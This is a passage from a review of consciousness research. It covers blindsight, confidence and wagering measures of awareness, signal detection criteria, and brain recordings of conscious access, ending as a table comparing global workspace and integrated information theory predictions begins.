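Finer rating scales have a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found ordinary blindsight in a patient, GR, when she answered yes or no. When she used a four-level scale instead, they concluded that her correct answers came from degraded conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, compared the two kinds of report in SL, a patient who had lost all of her left primary visual cortex. According to Phillips, she rated some of the answers she had called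 guesses as weak experience when she had that option, and she did no better than chance when she reported no experience.

GY's descriptions suggest what this vision might be like. He has compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background" and to a mouse under a blanket. He once suggested scoring his awareness of faint stimuli as minus one or minus two. Phillips argues that complete unawareness has no degrees, so some of what GY calls unawareness must be dim awareness. Phillips adds that GY, who has worked with these researchers since early adulthood and reads their papers, may have reasons to avoid saying that he sees.

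### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. Their argument relies on faint stimuli that stay still or move slowly. They say a vague sense that something happened can't explain how a patient tells a vertical line from a horizontal one. A conscious experience could explain it only if it were an experience of the line's orientation, and the reports Phillips cites rarely mention such specific features.

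They also read SL's results differently. She performed at chance in four of the five tasks but reported awareness on more than half the trials, so her awareness had little to do with the features she was judging. This weakens Phillips's use of the case too, because if SL could not do a task at all, we can't conclude anything about unconscious vision from her failure on trials without experience.

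Michel and Lau's main evidence comes from a 2011 experiment in which Persaud and others showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. If he could detect the stimuli equally well on both sides, his criterion for reporting awareness must have been about 1.7 standard deviations stricter on the blind side. Michel and Lau doubt that he could have kept up this difference merely out of habit in how he reported, because healthy people find it hard to apply separate criteria to different places. GY also placed high bets equally often on both sides, which counts against general caution as the explanation.

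They also defend their view that GY's criterion may be part of perception itself. Nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is there, yet people do not then experience a faint elephant, so activity may have to pass a perceptual criterion before it produces experience. In 2019 Miaomiao Jin and Lindsey Glickfeld altered the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex of mice, which shifted the animals' criterion but had little effect on their sensitivity. They changed the activity unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too fast for a mouse to adjust its decisions.

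### Phillips's answer and the data that bear on it

Phillips had anticipated much of this, arguing that equal accuracy does not imply equal vision because people can reach the same answer in different ways. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from its position, while someone who cannot recognise shapes might tell from its colour. GY may use different cues to judge the stimuli on his two sides, and be less willing to describe one of those cues as seeing. That would explain why his criterion differs between the sides, even though healthy people, who see in the same way on both, rarely show such a difference.

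Phillips considers the perceptual criterion an extra assumption that his account can do without. *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (Phillips 2021) likewise argues that researchers should start from a model with only conscious perception. Phillips also thinks that changing the wording or the rating scale is more likely to alter what patients are willing to say than what they perceive. Michel and Lau could accept that and still hold that a perceptual criterion also exists. They ask what evidence would persuade Phillips that awareness differs between two conditions with equal sensitivity, if he attributes every shift in criterion to reporting. Phillips replied to them again in 2021, and he still expects no measurement to settle the matter on its own.

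Some data on moving stimuli narrow the disagreement and give Phillips the better case. Azzopardi and Cowey found that, once they allowed for the difference between the tasks, GY was as sensitive to these stimuli when he said whether one was present as when he chose between two intervals. A strict criterion for reporting a stimulus is therefore enough to explain his denials. Stoerig and Barth also found a moving pattern that, when shown on his good side, looked to him the way a moving bar did on his blind side.

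Static stimuli gave a different result. GY was more sensitive in forced choices than in saying whether something was present, a difference that a strict criterion cannot produce if it stays fixed. Nor could Stoerig and Barth find anything on his good side that matched a static stimulus on the other. Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that his criterion might move about from trial to trial. If it varies with a standard deviation of *s*, measured in the same units as the evidence, the apparent sensitivity falls to

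d′ / √(1 + *s*²).

With *s* = 1, a true d′ of 1 would look like 0.71. Forced choices are unaffected, because they need no such criterion.

Both sides accept that this could have happened but disagree about why it would affect only static stimuli. Michel and Lau propose that GY has no experience of static stimuli and so has nothing to anchor his criterion to. Phillips proposes that GY has too little practice at using such weak vision, but Michel and Lau point out that nobody has shown that he uses motion on his blind side more than static stimuli. The evidence for unconscious vision is therefore strongest for static stimuli. It would be stronger if patients rated their experience of the exact feature they were judging and remained accurate on trials where they reported none.

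### What a single patient can show

One well-documented patient is enough to refute a claim about everyone. If DF can post a card through a slot whose angle she cannot judge, then accurate action does not always require accurate judgement. Researchers can also test the same person over thousands of trials, and they can compare GY's blind side with his sighted side, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison.

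It is much harder to infer from these patients how a healthy brain works. GY's accident happened in childhood, and scans suggest that his brain's connections have since reorganised. He also has a small lesion in the right parietal lobe, with unknown effects. Metal clips in DB's brain prevented researchers from mapping his damage properly, and he later seems to have regained some sight. Block believes in unconscious perception, but in Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception* he says he finds continuous flash suppression in healthy people more convincing than blindsight or neglect, because brain damage makes it uncertain how to interpret a patient's responses.

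GY, a well-known patient, may be unusual. In 2011 Dominic ffytche and Semir Zeki described two people, GN and FB, who had lost the primary visual cortex for part of their visual field and almost always reported with confidence that they saw things there. From the published data, Phillips roughly estimates their criteria at 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 1.87 for GY. Damage to the primary visual cortex does not by itself make people deny seeing, so GY's denials may result as much from something particular to him as from his lesion.

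## Confidence, wagers and belief

An unseen stimulus can change a person's answer without changing what they believe, which makes belief harder to test than report or action. When a masked 6 makes someone quicker to press the "larger" button, that person need not think that a 6 appeared, or that anything did. Nor does a blindsight patient who guesses because an experimenter insists on an answer need to believe that anything was there.

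To make a confident judgement, people must also be able to tell, at least roughly, when their answer is likely to be right. Belief involves more than this, because people can use a belief for purposes that no experimenter set up. Someone who believes that a light flashed on the right may wonder who switched it on, and will change their mind on learning that the lamp is broken. The experiments with hidden premises tested one such use, and found no reliable effect when people had to make an inference. Most other researchers have instead measured people's confidence or how much they will bet on their answers.

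### Putting money on an answer

Confidence ratings have two weaknesses that wagering money might remedy. According to *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009), people may not bother to report exactly how sure they feel, and they may understand words such as "aware" differently. Their answers also depend on how hard the experimenter presses them. In 1911 Édouard Claparède described an amnesic patient who pulled her hand away from him because he had once pricked it with a hidden pin. She denied remembering this, but when he kept asking why she had pulled away, she said one never knows who might be holding a pin.

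Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked people to bet on their own decisions. After each decision, a person stakes a small or a large sum, which they win if they were right and lose if they were wrong. Anyone who thinks they are even slightly more likely to be right than wrong should expect to earn the most, on average, by betting high. Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* describes the three tests, which the researchers published in 2007.

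The blindsight patient GY said whether a faint striped patch was present. He was right 70% of the time but bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. When he was aware of a stimulus, he bet high.

In the second test, healthy people memorised strings of letters such as XMTVR. The strings followed complicated rules, which the experimenters mentioned only afterwards and never explained. People then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They were right 81% of the time, and bet high on 45% of their correct judgements and 32% of their wrong ones. That works out to about 86% correct on high bets and 78% on low ones. With stakes of £1 and £2, they would have earned about 92p per string, compared with £1.24 if they had always bet high. So they had some idea of when they were right, but greatly underestimated how often they were.

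The last test used a card game in which two of four decks make money in the long run. People came to prefer the good decks, but usually turned over at least 30 cards from them before they began to bet high. This delay disappeared when the experimenters asked them what they knew about the game every ten cards. The questions may have made people aware of what they had learned, or prompted them to use something they already knew. *Performance Under Stress*, a more recent study of the game, supports the idea that conscious knowledge comes early. After the first block of cards, players who were not under stress could already rate the decks well enough to choose between them. But asking for those ratings may itself have encouraged people to think about the decks.

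### Loss aversion

A person who is purely guessing can expect to break even whatever the stake, so betting low does not improve their expected earnings. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher suggested that people bet low because they dislike losing more than they like winning. This could also make them bet low when they are fairly sure they are right.

Suppose a loss matters λ times as much to someone as an equal gain, and they think their answer is right with probability *p*. Raising the stake by £1 is then worthwhile only if

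*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

If λ is 1, the person should bet high whenever they are more than 50% sure, and if λ is 2, only when they are more than 67% sure.

In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) estimated loss aversion in 13 people. Participants decided whether a heavily masked string of letters was a word, then bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet varied between blocks from £1 to £10. Participants distinguished words from non-words equally well at every stake, but bet high less often after correct answers when more money was at risk. For the briefest strings, their bets also separated right answers from wrong ones less well as the high bet increased, with d′ falling from 0.91 at £1 to 0.50 at £10. If we used these bets to measure awareness, we would conclude that people became less aware of the same strings when the stakes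 rose.

The estimates of λ averaged 2.74 and ranged from 1.94 to 4.53. By the simple formula above, a person with the average λ would need to be 73% sure before betting high. GY was right 70% of the time, so he could have known exactly how accurate he was and still have preferred low bets. Loss aversion explains the low bets on letter strings less well, because people were right on 78% of them. Only someone near the top of Fleming and Dolan's range, where the threshold reaches 82%, would bet low at that accuracy. The comparison is rough because Fleming and Dolan's model also allows each extra pound to be worth less than the last.

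### Betting on a card instead

In *Gambling on the unconscious*, Dienes and Seth (2009) removed the possibility of loss. They had 100 students learn letter strings much as Persaud's participants had. One group bet one or two sweets on each judgement, and another said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. A third group chose whether winning a sweet would depend on their judgement being correct or on drawing the winning card from a shuffled pair. The researchers told these students to choose the card if they thought the choice made no difference.

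| How students expressed confidence | Judgements with low confidence | Extra accuracy when confidence was high |
|---|---|---|
| Bet one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points |
| Said "guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Bet on the judgement or on a card | 28% | 17 points |

Students who bet sweets appeared the least confident, and their bets distinguished good judgements from bad ones no better than asking students how confident they were. The researchers also measured risk aversion by asking what students would pay for a lottery ticket. Among those who bet sweets, the more risk-averse appeared to have less conscious knowledge. Risk aversion had no detectable effect in the other two groups.

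When students preferred the card, their judgements were still right 58% of the time, so they gave up a chance of winning a sweet that was eight percentage points better. Loss aversion cannot explain this choice. The result is good evidence that people can know something without realising that they know it. However, a sweet is a small incentive. The students could also see the strings clearly but lacked conscious knowledge of the rules, or of how good their judgements were, so the result doesn't show that an unseen stimulus can produce the same kind of knowledge.

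Anil Seth had already objected to the claim that bets measure awareness directly in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*. He argued that bets show what people know about their own decisions, which may differ from what they experience. GY's bets in the later experiment with matched accuracy support this view, because they did not differ between the two sides of his visual field, although his reports of awareness did.

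### Comparing two judgements

People must decide how sure they need to be before they bet high or give a high confidence rating. Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau used a task that avoids this in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (2015). Nine people viewed two intervals, only one of which contained a masked striped patch. They judged the tilt in both, though they could only guess when there was no patch, and said which judgement they trusted more. As *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024) explains, a habit of favouring one interval cannot distort the result, because the patch is equally likely to be in either.

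Peters and Lau asked people to judge the tilt of a masked patch in two intervals, only one of which contained the patch. If the masked information were unconscious, people should sometimes judge the tilt better than chance but trust both judgements equally. Instead, according to Knotts (2018), as soon as people could judge the tilt, they also trusted their judgement more for the interval that contained the patch. Much of the gap between accuracy and confidence in other masking experiments may therefore come from people's criteria for reporting confidence.

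Jimenez and colleagues describe an objection to this method. Someone may trust an interval because they noticed a flicker in it, without consciously seeing any tilt. The result would then show awareness of the flicker, but not of the tilt that guided the answer. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* used a similar test with pairs of slightly misaligned lines. It found inconclusive signs of unconscious perception when the lines appeared for about a thousandth of a second. Models in which people had only partial access to the information behind their choices fitted the data slightly better than models with full access.

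### Adding hidden evidence to visible evidence

People often make judgements by gathering evidence over time. Alexandra Vlassova, Chris Donkin and Joel Pearson tested whether some of that evidence can be unconscious. According to the Medical Xpress article *Study offers evidence of unconscious thinking impacting conscious decision making* (2014), volunteers judged whether grey dots shown to one eye were drifting left or right. For part of some trials, the other eye saw brightly coloured dots moving at random, which hid the grey ones.

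Hidden motion shown before or after visible motion made volunteers more accurate if the two matched and less accurate if they didn't. It had no effect unless the volunteers also saw some motion relevant to the decision. The results fitted a model in which noisy evidence gradually pushes a running total towards "left" or "right", and hiding the dots slows this process without stopping it. However, the volunteers became no more confident when hidden motion made them more accurate.

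The finding is uncertain. Matsumiya and Arai (2024), in *Does Unconscious Information Improve Perceptual Decision-making?*, argue that such experiments probably failed to keep the motion out of awareness. They followed the same procedure but hid the dots with continuous flash suppression, and found that the unseen motion improved neither accuracy nor confidence. The stronger suppression may have removed either glimpses of the motion or the information itself, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. If the original boost in accuracy was small, a similarly small rise in confidence would be easy to miss.

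### How much weight each arrow gets

Visibility may affect how people combine evidence as well as how much of it they have. *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* (de Lange, van Gaal and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 16 people watched five arrows, one after another, and decided whether more of them pointed left or right. The arrows lasted equally long on every trial, but on some trials a closely fitting mask made all five hard to see. In a separate test, people identified 31% of these arrows and 73% of the others. Guessing would give 17%, so the hard-to-see arrows were not completely invisible.

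People decided correctly on 60% of trials with masked arrows and 81% of trials with visible ones. Accuracy rose in both conditions when more arrows agreed, which means people combined evidence from several arrows even when they could hardly see them.

With visible arrows, the last one had less influence when the first four already agreed. With masked arrows, its influence didn't depend on the others. De Lange and colleagues interpret this to mean that people give less weight to new evidence once the answer is clear, a sensible strategy that requires awareness. But people could produce the same pattern without any strategy, if they always gave the five arrows equal weight, added some random noise, and chose whichever side was ahead. With enough noise for 81% accuracy, the direction of the last arrow changes the chance of answering "right" by about 43 percentage points when the first four cancel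 out, but by only 4 points when all four agree, because the decision is then almost certain anyway. With enough noise for 60% accuracy, the figures are 11 and 9 points, a difference that would be hard to detect.

It is harder to explain in this way why the first arrow affected the decision equally in both conditions, while later arrows counted for much more when people could see them. The masks had not simply made every arrow less effective. In a separate priming task, a single arrow affected response times by about the same amount whether it was hard to see (55 milliseconds) or easy (50 milliseconds). So awareness may help people keep evidence and give new evidence more weight, even when it adds nothing to an arrow's immediate effect on movement.

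Sixteen other people did the decision task and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With visible arrows, they were 1.07 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With masked arrows, the difference was only 0.05 points. They mostly gave masked arrows low ratings, which left little room for a difference. Within the three lowest ratings, though, accuracy still rose with confidence, so they seem to have had some insight into their accuracy with masked arrows, but much less than with visible ones.

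### Detecting an error about an unseen digit

People may be able to sense whether they gave a wrong answer about a digit they did not see. In *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013) tested this in two experiments, each with usable data from 13 participants. A digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, and a mask followed 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. Participants pressed a button to say whether the digit was above or below 5, then said whether they had seen it and whether they thought they had pressed the correct button.

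In the first experiment, participants heard an unpleasant noise if they took longer than 550 milliseconds to respond. When they had not seen the digit, they pressed the correct button no more often than chance, but they could tell better than chance whether they had been right. Charles and colleagues suggest that people responded before they had used all the information about the digit, and that they could use the rest when judging their response. In the second experiment, which had no deadline, both their responses and their judgements of those responses were better than chance when they had not seen the digit.

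Signal detection theory can explain how people judge their own accuracy without conscious perception. The evidence that makes a person answer "above 5" can be strong or weak, and answers based on strong evidence are more likely to be correct. Any system with access to the strength of the evidence can therefore estimate its own accuracy. Charles and colleagues conclude that above-chance confidence or betting does not prove conscious perception. Fleming and Dolan's results show that low bets do not prove its absence either.

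At delays of 33 and 50 milliseconds, participants reported seeing some digits, so they may also have glimpsed some that they called unseen. At 16 milliseconds, they could not tell whether a digit had appeared. Even at that delay, their error judgements in the first experiment were slightly better than chance, though the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.03).

In a pilot version, most people said they had made an error on every unseen trial. They began to distinguish right from wrong answers only after the experimenters explained that even random answers would be right half the time. They had information about their own accuracy but did not use it until someone asked them to guess, so it probably was not a belief about how they had done.

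People were far better at detecting errors about digits they had seen. When they pressed the wrong button after seeing a digit, electrodes over the middle of the head recorded a negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, within about 100 milliseconds. This signal was absent when they had not seen the digit, even if the mask had followed after the same delay. Charles and colleagues propose that people can estimate their chance of error unconsciously, but can identify a particular response as wrong only by comparing it with a correct response that they represent consciously. In support of this, Charles (2014) found that brain activity revealed the required response only when people were conscious of the digit. But the voltage cannot itself be awareness of the error, because Dumsky, Maier and colleagues found that people can notice an error without it (*Error Awareness Can Occur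 in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*).

### Equal accuracy, different reports

In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham tried to remove the usual difference in how much information people have about seen and unseen stimuli. They used metacontrast masking to create two conditions in which people discriminated targets equally well but reported seeing them at different rates, then compared brain activity between the two. Researchers could use the same design to test whether people remember a stimulus for longer, or reason with it better, when they are more likely to say they saw it.

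Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. FORRT's *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, by Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau in 2016. In *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment, but the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a forced-choice task that response bias could not affect.

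People can be equally accurate in two conditions even when their evidence differs. Suppose people judge whether a pattern tilts left or right, and say they are confident if the evidence for either side exceeds 1.5. In one condition, the evidence averages 0.5 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, both figures are twice as large. People are right 69% of the time in both conditions, because the signal and the noise double together. But they report confidence on 18% of trials in the first condition and 51% in the second. They use the same criterion in both without allowing for the extra noise, which Rahnev calls variance neglect in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026).

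Rahnev counts well over 50 studies in which researchers changed people's confidence in a perceptual judgement without a matching change in accuracy. People are more confident about which of two overlapping patterns is stronger if both have high contrast. They are also more confident after an easy trial, or if they were told during training that they were doing better than others. None of these methods makes the stimulus invisible, so a gap between confidence and accuracy, like the one Vlassova found, is not enough to show that the information was unconscious.

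### Can unconscious perception justify a belief?

Philosophers also disagree about whether unconscious perception can justify belief. Declan Smithies, in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), argues that only conscious perception can. When something moves in a blindsight patient's blind field, the patient's brain registers it. But if the patient has never learned how often their guesses are right, Smithies thinks they have no reason to believe that anything moved. Learning that such guesses are usually right would give them a reason, but that reason would be their record of success, which they consciously know about.

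Blindsight differs from ordinary sight in more than consciousness, which makes the example less decisive than it looks. The information is often poor, and patients seldom use it without a prompt. In their debate about unconscious perception, Phillips and Block also consider whether blindsight is perception at all. The patient DB matched colours purely by wavelength, whereas normal colour vision adjusts for lighting, so that a surface looks much the same colour at noon and at dusk. If DB was only responding to light rather than perceiving a coloured surface, his case cannot show what unconscious perception would justify.

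In *Unconscious perceptual justification* (2018), Jacob Berger, Bence Nanay and Jake Quilty-Dunn argue that unconscious perception can justify beliefs. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and an unconscious process can be reliable. Berger and his co-authors also pose a dilemma for those who give consciousness a special role in justification. If consciousness is a matter of function, the leading theories give it no feature that would let only conscious states justify beliefs. If it is something more than function, it is mysterious why justification should depend on it.

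A workspace theorist could answer the first part by saying that people can weigh broadcast content against other evidence. But this may explain why people can use a reason without explaining why they have one. Smithies would reject the second part because he thinks experience gives people reasons by presenting the world from their own point of view.

Vlassova's experiment, if the result holds up, is a better test case than blindsight because the volunteers made judgements they had some confidence in. Imagine two people who see the same faint motion and are equally confident that it went left. One of them has also taken in hidden motion to the left, and so is more likely to be right. If reliability is what justifies a belief, that person's belief is better justified. On Smithies's view, the two beliefs are equally justified, and it is reasonable for both people to be equally confident.

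## What brain recordings show when a stimulus becomes conscious

Reports, bets and button presses come at the end of a chain of events in the brain. Recordings can show how far along that chain an unseen stimulus has effects, and when those effects begin to differ from those of a seen one. Workspace theory predicts that the effects diverge late and abruptly, when the seen stimulus sets off ignition.

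### A masked digit, step by step

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds. A mask of letters appeared 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. Twelve participants said on each trial whether the digit was above or below 5, then rated its visibility by moving a cursor along a scale. Most ratings fell near one end or the other. The share of digits that participants saw rose steeply as the delay before the mask grew from 33 to 66 milliseconds, and changed little outside that range.

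The researchers recorded voltages from the scalp and subtracted the response to a mask alone, leaving the response to the digit. They estimated which parts of the brain had produced this response. Such estimates give the timing of brain activity precisely but its location only roughly.

| Time after the digit | Where activity appeared | Effect of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| from 85 ms | visual cortex on the side opposite the digit | almost none |
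| from 115 ms | visual cortex on both sides, parietal cortex | activity appeared only at delays above 33 ms |
| from 150 ms | lower temporal lobe, on the side opposite the digit | none at delays above 16 ms |
| from 180 ms | temporal lobes on both sides, and further forward | activity grew gradually with the delay |
| from 270–300 ms | frontal, parietal and temporal areas together, and visual areas again | activity rose steeply at the delays where people began to see the digit |

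Several of the earlier responses also grew as the digit became easier to see, so growth alone could not show which response marks conscious seeing. People's visibility ratings rose more between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds than they did just below and just above that range combined. Del Cul and colleagues looked for a brain response with the same pattern, and only the late response had it.

They also compared seen and unseen digits at a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds. Brain activity was the same for both until about 270 milliseconds, when it became stronger for the digits that people saw. Only nine participants had enough trials of each kind for this comparison. The unseen digits still produced a small late response, which faded within about half a second. Unseen information can therefore reach many of the same areas, at least briefly, which is compatible with the weak effects on stopping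 and task switching that Simon van Gaal found.

Recordings from electrodes inside the skull showed a similar pattern. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, masked words activated many areas, mostly in the first 300 milliseconds, but distant areas oscillated in step only when patients could see the words.

### Where a weak signal gets lost

Scalp voltages combine the activity of millions of neurons. In 2018 Bram van Vugt, Pieter Roelfsema and others recorded from much smaller groups of neurons in monkeys trained to report a faint spot by moving their eyes. They placed electrodes in the primary visual cortex, a later visual area called V4 and the prefrontal cortex.

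When a monkey reported the spot, its prefrontal neurons fired strongly and kept firing. When it missed the spot, the neurons fired more weakly and soon stopped. The signal could fail at any of several stages before reaching the prefrontal cortex. On some trials the early visual response was already weak, while on others it was normal but the signal faded at a later stage. When a small current stimulated the primary visual cortex directly, bypassing the eyes, the resulting signal also sometimes failed to reach the prefrontal cortex.

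The state of the monkeys' brains before the spot appeared affected both how well they detected it and how readily they reported one. *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* likewise found that people's brain activity before a stimulus influenced whether they consciously saw it and what they decided about stimuli they did not see. So even when the display is identical on every trial, seen and unseen trials may differ before the stimulus arrives, and the brain may not have equally good information about the stimulus in both.

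### Ignition as a bifurcation

Dehaene (2026), in *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, describes conscious access as a phase transition, an abrupt change of state like water freezing. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, show how neurons could produce one. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the states in which a system can settle. In their simplest model, one group of neurons excites itself and a second group restrains it. On the model's scale of excitation, this is what happens:

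1. Before the stimulus, activity can settle either near 0 or near 0.5. A level of about 0.2 separates the two.
2. The stimulus temporarily removes the lower resting place, so activity starts to climb towards the upper one. Random noise makes it climb faster on some trials than on others.
3. The stimulus ends, and the lower resting place returns.
4. If activity has already passed 0.2, it keeps rising and then sustains itself. If not, it falls back to 0.

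Two identical stimuli can therefore have very different outcomes, even though neither the stimulus nor the noise changes suddenly. A stronger stimulus is more likely to push activity past the dividing point.

Klatzmann and colleagues simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, using measured connections between them, and fed a weak current into the primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds. Activity there depended on the strength of the current and ended soon after the current stopped. In about 17 areas, mostly frontal and parietal, activity either jumped to a high level at around 200 milliseconds and stayed there, or dropped back close to its resting level.

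Neurons excite each other through fast receptors, called AMPA, and slower ones, called NMDA. The model needed AMPA receptors to carry signals forward quickly and NMDA receptors to keep the activity going. Realistic ignition occurred only if the proportion of NMDA receptors fell from sensory areas to higher ones. Measurements from 109 regions of the macaque cortex showed this predicted decline (r = −0.81).

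That is good support for the proposed mechanism, since Klatzmann and colleagues had not built the decline into the model. But it is not evidence that ignition makes a stimulus conscious, because they counted a simulated stimulus as detected if one prefrontal area stayed active, so no stimulus could have counted as detected without ignition. They accept that their mechanism could be right even if ignition is not a signature of conscious access.

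### Seeing or reporting?

In nearly all these experiments, people or monkeys reported what they saw. Someone who sees a digit and has to report it will also keep it in mind, decide how to rate it and prepare a movement. Any of these could produce the late activity.

*Effects of a Manual Response Requirement on Early and Late Correlates* describes two scalp signals that differ between seen and unseen stimuli. The first is a negative voltage over the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, and the second is a positive voltage over the parietal cortex at about 300 milliseconds. Hearing produces a similar pair of signals. The early signal fits Lamme's theory, which places experience in the visual areas, and the late one fits global workspace theory.

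Mika Koivisto and colleagues tried to separate awareness from the response by reversing the instructions. In one condition, people pressed a key only when they saw the stimulus, and in the other, only when they did not see it. According to *Visual awareness negativity is an early neural correlate of awareness*, the results favour the early signal, though this signal may only be a precondition for access.

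Koivisto's participants still had to judge whether they had seen something. In a no-report paradigm, participants don't have to make this judgment, and researchers infer what they saw from the display or from their eyes. In 2020 Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and others showed people pictures of animals and objects, and made the pictures visible or invisible by changing when the masks appeared. People had to report what they saw in only half the trials. Visible pictures produced a large late positive voltage, called the P3b, when people had to report them, and none when they didn't. The P3b is the main part of the late response in Del Cul and colleagues' experiment, and researchers had often treated it as a signature of consciousness.

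Binocular rivalry experiments gave a similar result for the frontal lobes. When each eye is shown a different image, people see one image for a few seconds and then the other. Stefan Frässle and colleagues chose images that had different effects on people's eye movements or pupil size, so the researchers could tell which image a person was seeing without asking. Much of the frontal activity that accompanied the switches disappeared when people no longer reported them.

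Other no-report studies still find widespread activity. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* describes scans of 65 people during a task with both report and no-report trials. Whether or not people reported the stimuli they perceived, those stimuli changed activity in many cortical areas and in structures beneath the cortex. Klatzmann and colleagues also cite rivalry experiments in which recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex revealed what the animal was seeing, without the animal reporting it.

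Michel and Jorge Morales defend prefrontal theories by arguing that the need to report does not explain the difference between seen and unseen trials, since people usually have to press a button on both. This is a fair reply to the claim that the button press causes the difference, but it is a weaker reply to Cohen's result, because a person who has seen a cat has more to remember and describe than a person who has seen nothing.

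### Listening without a task

In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021), Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues looked for ignition itself instead of a particular voltage. Twenty people heard faint vowels in continuous noise. In one session, they named each vowel and rated how audible it was. In the other, they heard the same sounds but only did unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic.

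Average activity cannot show whether the brain's response is all-or-none. A steep rise in the average could mean that every response gets stronger, or that more trials switch from a low state to a high one. The variation between trials distinguishes the two. Suppose activity averages 0 in the low state and 4 in the high state, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that a proportion *p* of trials end in the high state. The standard deviation over all the trials is then

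√(1 + 16*p*(1 − *p*)).

The measure of variation equals 1 when nobody hears the sound or everybody does, and 2.24 when half the trials end in the high state. Variation should therefore peak for sounds at the threshold of hearing.

In the session with reports, variation between trials was greatest at intermediate loudness from about 250 milliseconds after the sound. Before that, variation stayed flat or rose with loudness. From 250 to 700 milliseconds, a two-state model fitted the recordings better than a one-state model. The researchers could also use the two-state model to predict which sounds a person would report hearing, without training it on any reports.

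When people had no task with the sounds, the late positive voltage disappeared, as in Cohen's experiment, but the two-way split remained. The estimated sources of the split included the auditory cortex and the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, but not the areas that plan movements, which had been active when people had to respond. Seven people who had never done the reporting task showed the same late activity, so earlier practice at reporting does not explain it.

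Sergent and colleagues sometimes interrupted the no-task session to ask people what was on their minds. About 19% of the answers were "the sound", and the state of people's brain activity beforehand predicted when they would give that answer. This supports the workspace theory better than the older recordings, because nobody was preparing to report each sound. But a person may hear a vowel while thinking mainly about something else. The question identified sounds that people were mainly thinking about, and Lamme would expect them to experience many others.

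### How the criterion changes the recordings

Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues found that when researchers sort trials by what people say they saw, cautious reporting exaggerates what brain recordings seem to show about both conscious and unconscious processing (discussed in Liu, 2025, *Did you see it?*).

The cautious viewer from the signal-detection example shows why. Suppose a brain recording perfectly measures that viewer's evidence, which averages 0 on blank trials and 1 when a stimulus appears. A researcher sorts the trials by whether the viewer said "yes" and averages the recordings in each group.

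| Criterion | Stimulus, "yes" | Stimulus, "no" | Blank, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unbiased) | 1.51 | −0.14 | −0.51 |
| 2 (cautious) | 2.53 | 0.71 | −0.06 |

The difference between unseen stimuli and blanks is 0.37 for the unbiased viewer and 0.77 for the cautious one. Unconscious processing appears about twice as strong in the cautious viewer, although the two viewers differ only in their willingness to say "yes". The cautious viewer reports some stimuli as unseen even when the evidence for them is fairly strong, which raises the average response in the unseen group. Only the trials with the strongest evidence remain in the seen group, so the brain's response to seen stimuli also looks larger.

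Fahrenfort and colleagues found these effects in simulations and then in scalp recordings from two experiments in which they changed participants' criterion. The Perceptual Awareness Scale, which the consensus article recommends, did not prevent them. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about how far the brain processes unseen stimuli because one had more cautious participants.

In Sergent and colleagues' recordings, however, late activity on unheard trials stayed about the same no matter how loud the sound was, which a shifting criterion does not easily explain. If people said "not heard" whenever the evidence fell short of their criterion, activity on unheard trials should rise with loudness, as it rises from −0.06 to 0.71 for the cautious viewer in the table.

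### Two theories make predictions in advance

Proponents of the workspace theory and of integrated information theory agreed on a joint test, to be run by a neutral group called the Cogitate Consortium. The proponents wrote down their predictions, and what would count as failure, before anyone saw the results. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome.

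The study tested 256 people: 120 in a brain scanner, 102 with magnetoencephalography and 34 patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letter shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button for two particular images. When those two were a face and an object, for example, letters and invented shapes were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could study images that people saw but had no reason to report. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant images.

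| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
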